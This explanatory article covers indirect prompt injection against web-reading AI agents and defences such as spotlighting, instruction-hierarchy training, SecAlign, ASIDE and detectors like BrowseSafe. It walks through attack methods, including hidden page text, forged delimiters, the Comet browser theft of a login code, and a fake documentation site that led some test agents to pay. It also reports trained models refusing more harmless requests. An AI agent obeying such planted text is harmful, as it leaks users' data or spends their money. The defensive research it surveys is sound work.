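# Isolating and flagging untrusted web content fetched by AI agents

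## How a web page can redirect an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads input, calls a tool such as a page fetcher, a browser or an email account, reads the result, and repeats this until the task is done. People use agents to compare products, plan trips and fill in forms, and much of that work involves reading web pages that strangers wrote. A stranger can put instructions on a page in the hope that a visiting agent will follow them instead of its user's. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The attacker only has to put text where the agent will read it, and doesn't need a stolen password or a browser flaw.

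### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent for the best-reviewed hotel in a city at under 150 euros a night. The software around the model first assembles a context, which is all the text and images the model is given to choose its next step. The context contains the developer's standing instructions, a list of available tools, the user's request and often some facts about the user, such as a name, email address and travel dates. The model then writes a tool call to search the web, and the software runs the search and adds the results to the context. Next, the model writes a call to fetch a promising hotel's page, and the software downloads the page and adds its text, including guest reviews, to the context. The model's next output depends on everything in the context.

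One reviewer could add a note, after a line about the breakfast, telling AI assistants to send the guest's name and contact details to an outside web address. The agent had a good reason to fetch the page, the booking site is reputable, and the note arrived by the same route as a hundred honest reviews. If the agent's next tool call sends the user's details to that address, the attack has worked, and the user may see only a sensible hotel recommendation. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes nearly the same case, in which an agent doing holiday research encounters hostile text in a comment or review, and the result ranges from a poor recommendation to stolen card details.

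Following a stranger's instruction is more dangerous for an agent than for a chatbot because the agent works in a loop. A person can still ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but software carries out the agent's chosen action, and the hostile text usually stays in the context while the model chooses later steps.

### Why the model cannot simply ignore the review

Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, which developers have largely solved. In an SQL injection attack, somebody types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the form's contents to the database separately, so that the database never treats the contents as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language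 models offer no such separation. The software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the hotel page into a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and the model predicts the next token from all of it. Labels can show which part came from the user and which from a tool, but the labels are tokens in the same sequence. A model can be trained to give them weight, but nothing in the way it processes tokens enforces them.

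For this reason David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that an outsider tricks into using them on the outsider's behalf. He doubts that language models can be completely fixed the way ordinary confused deputies can, and advises designers to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack instead of waiting for a fix.

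A model that can obey instructions in a web page may not always do so. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, thought there was a very good chance that a model would follow an instruction it found in a page. That now looks too pessimistic for the better models. However, Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, found that Claude models that ignored a site's planted instructions by default obeyed them in seven of nine runs when the user's prompt told them to follow the site's directions.

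*Indirect prompt injection* is the placing of instructions in content an agent reads, to make it do something its user did not ask for. It is called indirect because the attacker never talks to the agent. This distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which the user tries to get a model to break its own rules. Willison, who popularised the term "prompt injection", complains that developers who confuse the two often dismiss the whole subject, because they don't think a model that embarrasses its maker will harm them.

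*Untrusted content* is content that neither the user nor an accountable site owner vouches for. The definition applies to pieces of text rather than whole sites. For example, a booking company vouches for the room prices it displays but not for its guests' reviews. Lawrence (2025) argues in *AI Injection Attacks* that restricting agents to well-known sites would therefore still leave them exposed, because many of those sites carry comments, advertisements and snippets from elsewhere, any of which could hold an injection.

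### Fetching text and driving a browser

Agents reach the web in two main ways, and the difference affects both what the model reads and what it can do afterwards.

A fetch tool downloads a page and returns its text, which can include text that no human visitor would see. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, built a fake council page about bin collections and planted six instructions in it, most of them hidden from human readers. Text extractors do not apply a page's styling, so they return white text on a white background as ordinary text, along with any block that the styling tells browsers not to display. Four of the six instructions came out looking just like the collection days. The extractor dropped only the other two, one in an HTML comment and one in an image's description.

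Stripping a page down to text also removes clues that some of it was hidden. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang et al., 2026) reports a test in which 13 models summarised pages containing 100 injections taken from real websites. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs when they received plain text and in 1.1% when they received the HTML. Part of that gap arose because the HTML was so long that a fifth of those runs ended in errors. But the rate was also 1.1% when the models received a compact snapshot of the rendered page, which kept the page's structure and caused few errors. Models therefore seem to resist injections better when they can see that somebody hid the text.

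A browser agent opens pages, clicks and types, often in a browser where the user is already logged in to other sites. The main worry is that a malicious page could use the agent to reach those accounts. In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib reported a demonstration against Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, in *Agentic Browser Security*. A user clicked a button to summarise a Reddit discussion in which one comment contained hidden instructions. Comet's assistant then went to the user's Perplexity account page, collected the email address, triggered a login code, read the code in the user's open Gmail account and posted the address and code in a reply to the comment, where the attacker could read them. The same-origin policy, the browser rule that keeps one site from reading another's pages, did not prevent this because the assistant acted as the user. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes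 a competing browser, but they published the steps, and Perplexity acknowledged the flaw.

Some browser agents have less freedom than this. Roesner and Kohlbrenner, in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, compared seven products in early 2026. The most restrictive gave the model limited information about the page in a fixed format, while most of the least restrictive let it operate the browser much as a person would. In the hotel search, an agent with only a fetch tool can leak what is already in its context, whereas an agent in a logged-in browser can also open the user's inbox and leak what it finds there.

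### Sources, sinks and the lethal trifecta

Hostile text can do damage only if the agent reading it has a capability the attacker can misuse. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes this with two terms from older security work. A *source* is a way to influence the system, and a *sink* is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party, following a link or using a tool. In the hotel case, the review is the source and the agent's ability to request any web address is the sink. Together they leak the user's details. If the agent had no way to send data out, the review could not cause that leak.

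David C suggests estimating how bad a sink is by imagining that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools and asking what the worst outcome would be. That outcome is fairly mild if the agent can only search for hotels, but more serious if it can also read email and make payments.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" singles out the combination of capabilities that allows data theft:

- access to the user's private data;
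- exposure to untrusted content;
- the ability to communicate with the outside in a way that could carry the data away, which security people call exfiltration.

An attacker needs all three parts of the trifecta, but they are easy to combine. A plain page fetcher supplies two of them, since it brings in strangers' text and can also send data out. The model can write anything into a web address, and whoever runs the server can read it. Adding the user's name and email address to the context supplies the third. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such leaks by mid-2025, and notes that the vendors usually responded by blocking the route the data took out, which did not stop the model from following instructions in the text it read.

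The trifecta covers only theft, but an agent can do harm without leaking any secrets. It can pay a fraudulent invoice, or recommend the second-best hotel because a reviewer told it to. "Source" and "sink" are more general terms, but even they fit the hotel example loosely, because the harm comes through the agent's answer, which can't be blocked without making the agent useless. Limits on tools can therefore prevent a leak without preventing a bad recommendation.

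### What people have found on live websites

Until recently, most of the evidence came from demonstrations. An April 2026 study by Khodayari and colleagues is one of the first large attempts to count injections that site owners and visitors have put online. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then checked the matches because many were tutorials or news stories about prompt injection. They found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, brought the total to 15,387 injections.

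| Aim | Injections | Hosts | What the text typically attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Make it produce junk |
| Protect data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Forbid reuse of personal or copyrighted material |
| Identify AI bots | 3,096 | 245 | Make an automated visitor give itself away |
| Override with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 | Swap the task for an arbitrary one |
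| Manipulate reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Promote a product, a source or a job candidate |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | Extract hidden instructions or secrets |

Some injections have several aims, so the counts add up to more than the total. Most of these texts come from people who dislike AI crawlers or want to play a joke on them. Site operators had placed 80.6% of the injections in the Common Crawl sample. In the full collection, about 87% of the injections were invisible to human visitors. Page counts exaggerate the number of people involved. For example, one template with a request for a story on some topic appeared on 1,463 pages belonging to two hosts.

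The hotel attack was rare in both its placement and its goal. Only 1.8% of the Common Crawl injections were comments or similar user contributions, and only four injections in the whole collection tried to extract secrets other than the system's instructions.

This offers little reassurance. Common Crawl holds little from behind login walls, and a site can show hostile text to AI agents while serving a clean page to the archive's crawler. More importantly, a search for known phrases misses attacks that are worded differently. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found are outright attempts to override the model's task, but a phrase list built around such overrides was unlikely to find much else. OpenAI, which sees attacks on its own products, reports that the most effective ones increasingly resemble social engineering, with plausible messages that give a pretext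 and make a reasonable-sounding request. Khodayari and colleagues' search is therefore probably best at finding the attacks that are least likely to work, and they present their total as a lower bound.

In *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Brunner, Liu and Pande of Google searched Common Crawl and also found mainly pranks, attempts to improve search ranking and crude experiments, but the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Andrews looked only at HTTP headers, the technical lines a server sends with each page. Browsers do not show these lines, but some fetch tools pass them to the model. In 217 million responses from September 2026, she found 7,959 sites with a header written for AI systems. Nearly all pointed agents to further resources. Thirty contained injection attempts, of which 22 were pranks.

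Criminals do use this technique. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in July 2026, describes two cases. One was a site posing as the documentation of a Python software library. Its makers had pushed it up the search results so that an agent working on a coding problem might find it unprompted. They placed text off-screen, and again in metadata meant for search engines, falsely claiming that a three-dollar licence key would clear an error. Zscaler tested the site on an agent with a browser and a payment tool with no spending limit, using no real money. Of the 26 models it ran the agent with, four made the payment.

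It is less clear whether any agent outside the laboratory has paid. SC Media reported that the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the site requested. The site also took cards, so an agent could have paid without the payment appearing in the wallet. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media he suspected the attacker kept the sums small to stay under the spending limits people set for their agents.

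Zscaler's other case was a copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, at a look-alike address. The copy contained hidden text labeling it the official site. Two of the 26 models treated it as official: GPT-5.4 when it saw the copy alongside other web sources but not the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it saw the copy alone. No model was fooled when the real site was available for comparison. The attack relied on the user believing the agent's answer and did not require a payment tool or private data.

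### Marking, detecting, isolating and blocking

People often combine these four defences, which act at different points in the loop. Marking means labelling or transforming the text of the hotel page so that the model can read all of it but still tell it from the user's instructions. Detecting means running a classifier over the page and flagging it if it seems to contain an injection. Isolating means limiting what hostile text can reach if it gets through, for instance by giving the reviews to a separate model that has no tools. Blocking means stopping the agent from loading the page or sending the request, which loses the honest reviews along with the hostile one.

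## Marking fetched text as untrusted

Marking labels text with its source, and the model has a standing instruction to treat marked text as material to read, not as instructions to follow. The software around the model marks every fetched page, hostile or not, and removes nothing. Because marking doesn't involve judging pages, it can't miss a hostile one or flag a harmless one, as a detector can. For the same reason, it doesn't alert anyone to a hostile page, even if that page hijacks the agent.

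### Spotlighting

This approach is usually called spotlighting, a name introduced by Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, which describes three forms of it. Each form changes the fetched text and explains the change in the developer's instructions. Suppose the fetched text includes an honest guest's review that reads "Good breakfast, quiet room."

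| Form | What the software does | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | Puts a symbol before and after the text | `<<Good breakfast, quiet room.>>` |
| Datamarking | Replaces each space with a symbol | `Good^breakfast,^quiet^room.` |
| Encoding | Rewrites the text in a standard code, here base64 | `R29vZCBicmVha2Zhc3QsIHF1aWV0IHJvb20u` |

Delimiters mark only the start and end of the fetched text, so a sentence in the middle of a long page may be thousands of words from the nearest one. Datamarking repeats the signal at every word. Encoding makes the whole passage look unlike an instruction, but the model has to decode the text before using it.

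Hines and colleagues at Microsoft generated 1,000 documents, each with a planted instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. They asked three OpenAI models, the newest being the June 2023 version of GPT-4, to summarise the documents or answer questions about them. An attack counted as successful only if the keyword replaced the answer, so a proper summary that mentioned the keyword in passing counted as a failed attack.

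In one summarising test, GPT-3.5 Turbo followed instructions planted in roughly 60% of the documents, and a plain warning not to obey the document barely helped. Delimiters cut the rate by about half. Datamarking cut it to 3.1% for summaries and 8% for questions, and encoding cut it to 0% for summaries and 1.8% for questions. Datamarking did not affect the model's scores on four standard language tests. With encoded text, however, GPT-3.5 Turbo made decoding mistakes, sometimes invented content, and did much worse on the same kinds of test. GPT-4 handled encoded text well on most of them. Hines and colleagues therefore recommended encoding only for the most capable models of the time and datamarking for the rest, and did not recommend delimiters for any model.

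These numbers are now mainly of historical interest because the attacks were simple variations on one idea, nobody adapted them to the marks, and the models had no tools to misuse. Later tests on agents have mostly covered delimiters, with poor results. *AgentShield* (2026) reports that the delimiters built into AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated email, banking, travel and workplace-chat tasks, gave no benefit or made matters worse for three of four models. One of the four, GPT-5-mini, resisted every attack even without delimiters, so they could not improve its resistance. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, found that delimiters hardly changed GPT-4o-mini's security, running costs or performance on ordinary tasks.

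It is also uncertain why spotlighting works when it does. Hines and colleagues supposed that the marks make a text's origin more obvious to the model, but said they did not clearly understand the mechanism. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's researchers inserted a mark every eight characters into the parts of an email that an attacker could control. When they varied the set-up, they found that the marks worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the planted command, so that the model was less likely to read it as a command, while the rest of the email stayed clear enough to summarise. They expected the method to work poorly in some languages. If they are right, the marks protect the model partly by garbling the attack, and may do little to help it recognise who wrote the email.

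### Training models to respect the source

Developers can explain the marks in a prompt, and they can also train the model to act on them. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank instructions by source, with the developer's system message first, then the user's request, then tool outputs, including web pages. The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction if it is aligned with the higher ones, and ignore it if it conflicts with them or is unrelated to them.

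"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes training a model on aligned instructions, which are consistent with higher-ranking ones, and misaligned instructions, which conflict with them. For aligned instructions, the researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For misaligned instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction. Robustness improved by up to 63% on their tests, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training. Only describing the hierarchy in the system message helped far less. The trained model also refused more harmless requests in two tests where the requests were designed to resemble attacks.

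For web browsing, they simplified by treating every instruction on a website as misaligned. This seems to conflict with their own example of an aligned instruction, a link that tells readers to click for a basketball score, because an agent looking for the score may have to click it.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a more recent OpenAI paper, defines the ranking more precisely. It starts with the set of all possible responses and goes down the ranks, from system to developer to user to tool. At each rank, it keeps only the remaining responses that satisfy that rank's instructions. If none do, the model disregards the conflicting instructions and the set stays the same.

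Taken literally, this rule resolves conflicts between instructions but doesn't block added instructions that conflict with nothing. The hostile hotel review contains an instruction to send the guest's details somewhere, which an agent can do while still finding a good hotel. The rule would therefore permit both unless a higher-ranked instruction forbids sharing personal details. Wallace and colleagues' broader definition also excludes unrelated instructions, so it covers this case better.

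Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against a second model that kept searching for instructions GPT-5-Mini would wrongly obey. Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. They then paid 127 people to attack the models, offering a bounty for success and letting them refine their attempts. The attackers beat the original model on 36.2% of the tasks they attempted and the trained model on 11.7%, although they made more attempts per task against the trained model. Most of these tasks involved things like keeping a password secret rather than browsing the web. Users' preference scores fell slightly after the training. The training also included harmless requests that look forbidden, and the model refused far more often when these were left out.

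*SecAlign*, a training method that anyone can apply to an open model, gives untrusted text its own message type and teaches the model to answer the user's instruction instead of one planted in the data. Each training example pairs a good answer with a bad one, and training makes the good answer more likely relative to the bad one than it was in the original model. *SecAlign* (2024) warned that the method was not a complete solution, and *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) found that the method could make agents nearly useless. The planted instructions in the training data always came at the end, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. At the start of an agent's task, the last instruction is the user's request, and the model sometimes answered it with an empty message.

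They fixed this by putting about half the planted instructions at the beginning and using the model's own earlier answers as training examples. The table shows their results for Llama-3.3-70B on AgentDojo and on WASP, a set of web-navigation tasks. The attack figures are the share of test cases in which the attacker achieved their goal.

| Test | Original model | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
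| AgentDojo, ordinary tasks completed | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| WASP, ordinary tasks completed | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| WASP, successful attacks | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0% |

SecAlign's perfect score on AgentDojo means little, because an agent that does almost nothing is hard to misuse. The jump to 84.5% is also less impressive than it looks, because the original Llama model often failed to produce a working tool call or got stuck in loops, and the training happened to fix these faults. Results for Qwen3.6-27B, a 2026 model without these faults, are a better guide. Successful attacks fell from 26.7% to 2.2%, while completed tasks fell only from 89.7% to 87.6%.

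Attackers who adapt to the defence succeed more often. When they had full access to the model's internals, searching for effective wording worked in 47.1% of cases on a test without tools, down from 98.1% for the original model. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports an outside test on AgentDojo with six adaptive attacks that didn't need this access. These attacks succeeded an average of 12.5% of the time against one small model with Meta-SecAlign training and 5% against another. A newer training method lowered these rates to 2.9% and 3.8%. Chen and colleagues themselves write that prompt injection is not solved.

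### Building the mark into the model

In all these methods, the model starts from the same internal representation of a word whether the user or a stranger wrote it. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) uses a different representation for data than for instructions. A language model first turns each token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. ASIDE leaves the embeddings of instructions alone and rotates those of data by 90 degrees, taking the numbers in pairs and turning each pair (a, b) into (−b, a). The word "send" in a hotel review then enters the model as a different list of numbers from "send" in the user's request. The change adds no parameters, but the model needs further training to make use of it.

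Zverev and colleagues trained six open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters this way, using ordinary instruction-following examples without attacks. Compared with the same models trained to read begin and end markers, ASIDE lowered average attack success from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of indirect injections and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. Utility stayed about the same, except for one mixed result.

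Two further experiments support the researchers' explanation. They identified a pattern of activity inside Llama 3.1 8B that signals an instruction, and found it on 39% of the tokens of planted instructions in the ordinary model but on 15% with ASIDE. When they gave the planted instructions unrotated embeddings, the ASIDE model obeyed them almost twice as often, so the rotation itself provides some of the protection. However, their tests used single exchanges, and an agent's context can grow over dozens of steps.

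### What has to go right

The argument for marking has three premises: the model recognises the mark, an attacker cannot imitate it, and the model obeys the rule attached to it.

Evidence suggests that text that sounds like a user can register as user text in a model, even when an ordinary label says otherwise. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) labelled identical passages of web text as coming from different sources and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. They then relabelled real user messages as tool output. If the labels had worked, the classifier would have reported a tool. Instead, across four open models, it put the probability that the text came from a user at 76–88%, and the probability of a tool never exceeded 20%.

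Ye and colleagues grouped 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file by how strongly the model registered the planted request as the user's. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest group and 70% in the highest. The researchers ran the classifier only on models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger ones may differ. ASIDE may fare better because it alters the representation directly. But a label that people can easily see in the context may have little influence inside the model.

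Recognizing untrusted text also requires the software to label it correctly. An agent might save a summary of the hotel page in its notes and later load those notes alongside the developer's instructions. The stranger's text would then have a trusted label, and training would make things worse because the model has learned to give text with that label more weight. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) therefore treats correct labelling as a security requirement.

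Attackers can imitate some marks. An attacker who learns which delimiters a developer uses can write them into a review and appear to end the untrusted passage early. Hines and colleagues suggest using a new random mark for every model call. If the mark is five characters drawn from a set of 20, an attacker has one chance in 3.2 million of guessing it. They also suggest placing marks at random points, because datamarking would otherwise miss text without spaces. A separate message type is safer still if the software prevents page text from closing it, and ASIDE has no written mark to copy.

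Still, an attacker may not need to escape the untrusted passage. A hotel page contains both the hotel's prices and its guests' reviews, and a mark around the whole page doesn't separate them. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes text that imitates the boundaries within a tool's output, so that the model mistakes an attacker's text for a trusted field. On AgentDojo, planted instructions succeeded in 0.2% of cases against a hardened model, while these imitations succeeded in 49.1%. In some cases the agent accepted a false entry even though the attacker had failed to forge the mark and used the wrong random code.

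Nobody can guarantee that a model will not obey instructions in marked text. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) considers any marking that keeps different texts different, as a useful marking must. It proves that for every model that obeys a planted instruction in plain text, there is a possible model that obeys it in marked text. Security therefore cannot be proved from the marking alone, because it depends on an assumption about the model that the analysis cannot check. For example, a model that can decode a Base64 review well enough to summarise it can also decode an instruction planted in it.

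Current models seem to resist many attacks, but perhaps not because they follow the rule against taking instructions from data. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 followed planted instructions in 0.2% of AgentDojo cases but in 52.6% of cases on SEP, a test that plants an unrelated and mostly harmless task in the data. Gemini 3 Pro's rates were 2.3% and 74.6%. A model that took no instructions from data would score low on both. These models may instead be rejecting requests that look like attacks, which would help against a demand for card details but less against a polite request to recommend a particular hotel.

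### When the user wants the instructions followed

A user might ask an agent to install a program by following the guide on the program's website. The guide is untrusted because a stranger wrote it and the user hasn't checked it, but it consists almost entirely of instructions. The agent can't do the job if it obeys the rule against following instructions in marked text, and if it ignores the rule, it treats every line of the guide as an instruction from the user. The same problem appeared on a small scale in Andrews's header test, where Claude models usually obeyed a site once the user had told them to follow its directions.

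Agents tend not to follow the rule. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) reports tests based on 500 real README files, the documents that usually explain how to install software. When harmful steps were added to the READMEs, a commercial agent leaked private files in up to 85% of attempts. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) describes an agent running Anthropic's Opus model that read a README carefully, then ran the setup script the README recommended without opening the script first.

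*RAISED* (2026) points out that a site may legitimately tell an agent to enter a code it has sent to the user's inbox. A hotel might do this to confirm a booking. But in the attack on the Comet browser, fetching a code from the user's inbox was a step in stealing an account. Marking text as untrusted records only where the instruction came from, so to distinguish these cases the agent also needs to know what the user authorised and where the code will go.

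The methods in this section mostly don't address this case. Wallace and colleagues trained their model to ignore all instructions on websites, Zverev and colleagues assume that the system's designer has fixed which text is data, and Chen and colleagues say they can't protect an agent that must itself decide which input to follow. Wang and colleagues reviewed 41 published defences of all kinds and judged that 34 could not handle tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent reads while working. A developer could narrow the rule, for instance by letting the agent follow the guide's installation steps but not any instructions to read private files or send anything out. The model might still break that rule, so the surrounding software would have to enforce it.

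### Marking in current products

Google uses marking in Chrome. Parker (2025) writes in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that the browser uses techniques like spotlighting to make Gemini strongly prefer the user's and system's instructions to anything on the page, and that Google also trains Gemini on known attacks. He doesn't specify which form of spotlighting. He calls the model that plans the agent's actions "inherently vulnerable" to injection because it reads web content. Chrome adds separate checks on the agent's actions.

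OpenAI's input format for its models ranks sources by role, with tool results in a separate role at the bottom. Developers who use such models may gain little from adding reminders to the prompt. When Guo and colleagues repeated the higher-ranking instruction after the untrusted text, the original GPT-5-Mini became more robust but lost a little capability. The version they had trained generally gained less robustness from reminders and other added safeguards and lost more capability. Some of these measures made it both less robust and less capable.

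## Detecting hostile pages

A detector is a classifier that scores fetched content for signs of an injection. The software flags the content if the score passes a threshold the developer sets.

A flag has no effect until the software acts on it, and the harm from a false alarm (a flag on a harmless page) depends on how the software responds.

| Response | What the software does | Cost of a false alarm |
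|---|---|---|
| Score only | Records the score or passes it to another check | Almost nothing |
| Warning | Tells the model to be careful with the page | The model may ignore useful text |
| Removal | Deletes the suspect passage | A missing sentence or two |
| Stopped action | Leaves the page in place but refuses the agent's next step | A stalled task |
| Blocked page | Keeps the whole page from the model | Everything on the page |

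Anthropic's browser agent uses classifiers to detect commands in hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive interface elements. When they detect one, the software adjusts Claude's behaviour, which is one of the milder responses to a hostile page. Chrome instead stops actions, according to Parker's account of its design.

### Building and placing a detector

The simplest approach is to put a small classifier between the fetch tool and the planner, the model that chooses the agent's actions. The planner receives a page only after the classifier has passed it. This delays every fetch, so some products run the classifier and planner at the same time. In Chrome, a classifier checks the page while the planner chooses an action, and the browser blocks actions based on content that seems to target the model. This avoids most of the delay, but it is safe only if the software waits for the classifier's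 result before acting.

Developers can ask a general-purpose model whether a page contains an injection, or train a smaller model on labelled examples. Training is difficult because ordinary web pages are full of instructions. They tell visitors to click a button or enter a code, and their HTML contains hidden fields and comments for legitimate reasons. A classifier trained on simple examples may learn to recognise little more than hidden fields or a few words common in attacks.

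### BrowseSafe

*BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for AI browsers. The team, from Purdue University and Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, built 14,719 realistic pages from 100,000 anonymised tool outputs from a browser agent with millions of users. They used 11,039 pages for training and 3,680 for testing. About half the pages contain one of 11 types of attack, placed in hidden parts of the HTML or worked into visible text. Nearly all the pages, hostile or not, also contain harmless features that resemble attacks.

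These features make detection harder. The team tested more than 20 models and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hostile pages caught and the share of harmless pages passed. It was about 90% on the few pages without such features and 81% on pages with three of them. The models were also better at finding hidden attacks than visible ones. Balanced accuracy was about 91% for attacks in HTML comments, but about 75% for attacks rewritten to fit into an ordinary paragraph. A hostile note in the middle of a hotel review is therefore one of the harder attacks to detect.

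Zhang and colleagues built their own detector by fine-tuning an open Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. In the table, recall is the share of hostile pages that a detector flags, precision is the share of flagged pages that are hostile, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe | 84.1% | 97.8% | 0.904 | Under 1 second |
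| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 80.5% | 93.1% | 0.863 | 23 seconds or more |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 79.2% | 93.0% | 0.855 | About 2 seconds |
| PromptGuard-2, 86 million parameters | 22.1% | 98.3% | 0.360 | 0.19 seconds |

BrowseSafe had an advantage because its training pages came from the same process as the test pages. The researchers expect most of the other models would match or beat it with the same training. Its speed matters at least as much as its small lead in accuracy, since few people would wait half a minute for each page.

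The researchers also retrained the detector with some material left out, to test it on unfamiliar data. F1 was 0.935 on unfamiliar websites, slightly above the baseline of 0.905. It fell to 0.863 on unfamiliar types of attack and to 0.788 on attacks in unfamiliar parts of the page. The detector seems to rely partly on where attacks usually appear, which an attacker can easily change.

In the full BrowseSafe design, the software splits long pages into pieces, checks them in parallel and rejects the page if the detector flags any piece. It then gives the planner a placeholder that describes what happened without repeating the attack. This rule is cautious, but it makes false alarms more likely on longer pages. If each piece of a harmless page had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a ten-piece page would have an almost 10% chance of being rejected. The accuracy figures above come from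 whole pages, so they don't include this effect.

### Why most flags could be wrong

Half of BrowseSafe's test pages were hostile. On the open web the share is tiny, and this changes what a flag means.

Suppose agents fetch 1,000,000 pages, of which 100 are hostile, and a detector catches 99% of the hostile pages but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 99 hostile pages and misses one, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless pages. About 1% of its 10,098 flags are correct.

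More generally, let p be the share of pages that are hostile, r the share of hostile pages the detector catches, and f the share of harmless pages it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are right is then

rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

When p is very small, the result depends mostly on f. In the example, raising the catch rate from 99% to 100% would add one correct flag. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% instead would remove about 9,900 false flags, and about half of the remaining flags would be right. BrowseSafe's published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 1.7% of harmless test pages. If one page in 10,000 were hostile, only about one in 200 of its flags would be right, even though its precision in the test was 97.8%.

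If the software blocked every flagged page in the example, it would lose about 101 harmless pages for each hostile page it kept out. Blocking would be worthwhile only if a hostile page did at least 101 times as much harm, on average, as losing a harmless one. That could easily be true for an agent that can make payments. It is less likely for an agent that only searches for hotels, especially as many injections wouldn't work on it.

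Milder responses make weak flags more useful. The software could delete only the suspect sentence, or keep the page but stop the agent from sending private data while the page is in its context. A false alarm would then usually do little harm. The software could also send flagged pages to a slower, more accurate detector, as Zhang and colleagues suggest for borderline cases. If a second detector had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, 98 correct alarms and about 100 false ones would remain. Real detectors' errors probably overlap, because a harmless page that resembles an attack can trigger both.

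The figure of one in 10,000 won't apply to every agent. Khodayari and colleagues found injections in only about eight pages per million, but their search missed any with unfamiliar wording. An agent that reads email from strangers may meet attacks more often, because attackers can choose whom to email.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a partly overlapping team, examined pages that a deployed browser agent had read and that either a classifier had flagged or a keyword search had matched. About 1.09 million remained after duplicates were removed. Three language models then voted on each page, and by their vote only 58,036, or 5.3%, contained an injection. Because the pages include both classifier flags and a sample of keyword matches, the 5.3% isn't the precision of any one detector.

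### False alarms on agents' own data

An agent can read many pages in one task, so even a low false-alarm rate can interrupt a large share of tasks. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages, an agent that reads 50 of them has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured this problem on 15 detectors. He first replayed the correct tool calls from two sets of simulated agent tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without a model or an attacker, so every result was certain to be harmless. He then planted attacks, replayed the calls, and counted any result that differed from the clean version as injected.

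False-alarm rates on the harmless results ranged from zero to over 90%. PIGuard, a detector that some earlier comparisons had recommended, flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless results. Because one flag can stop a task, these false alarms would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks. One flagged result, a message confirming a password change, received the highest possible score.

Good results on one test often didn't carry over to another. Liu set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless items. At that setting, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a set of emails, tables and coding questions, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA examples. It also included most of the attacks Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard did no better on these than on attacks missing from its training data, so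 training on an attack's wording didn't help when the surrounding text had a different form.

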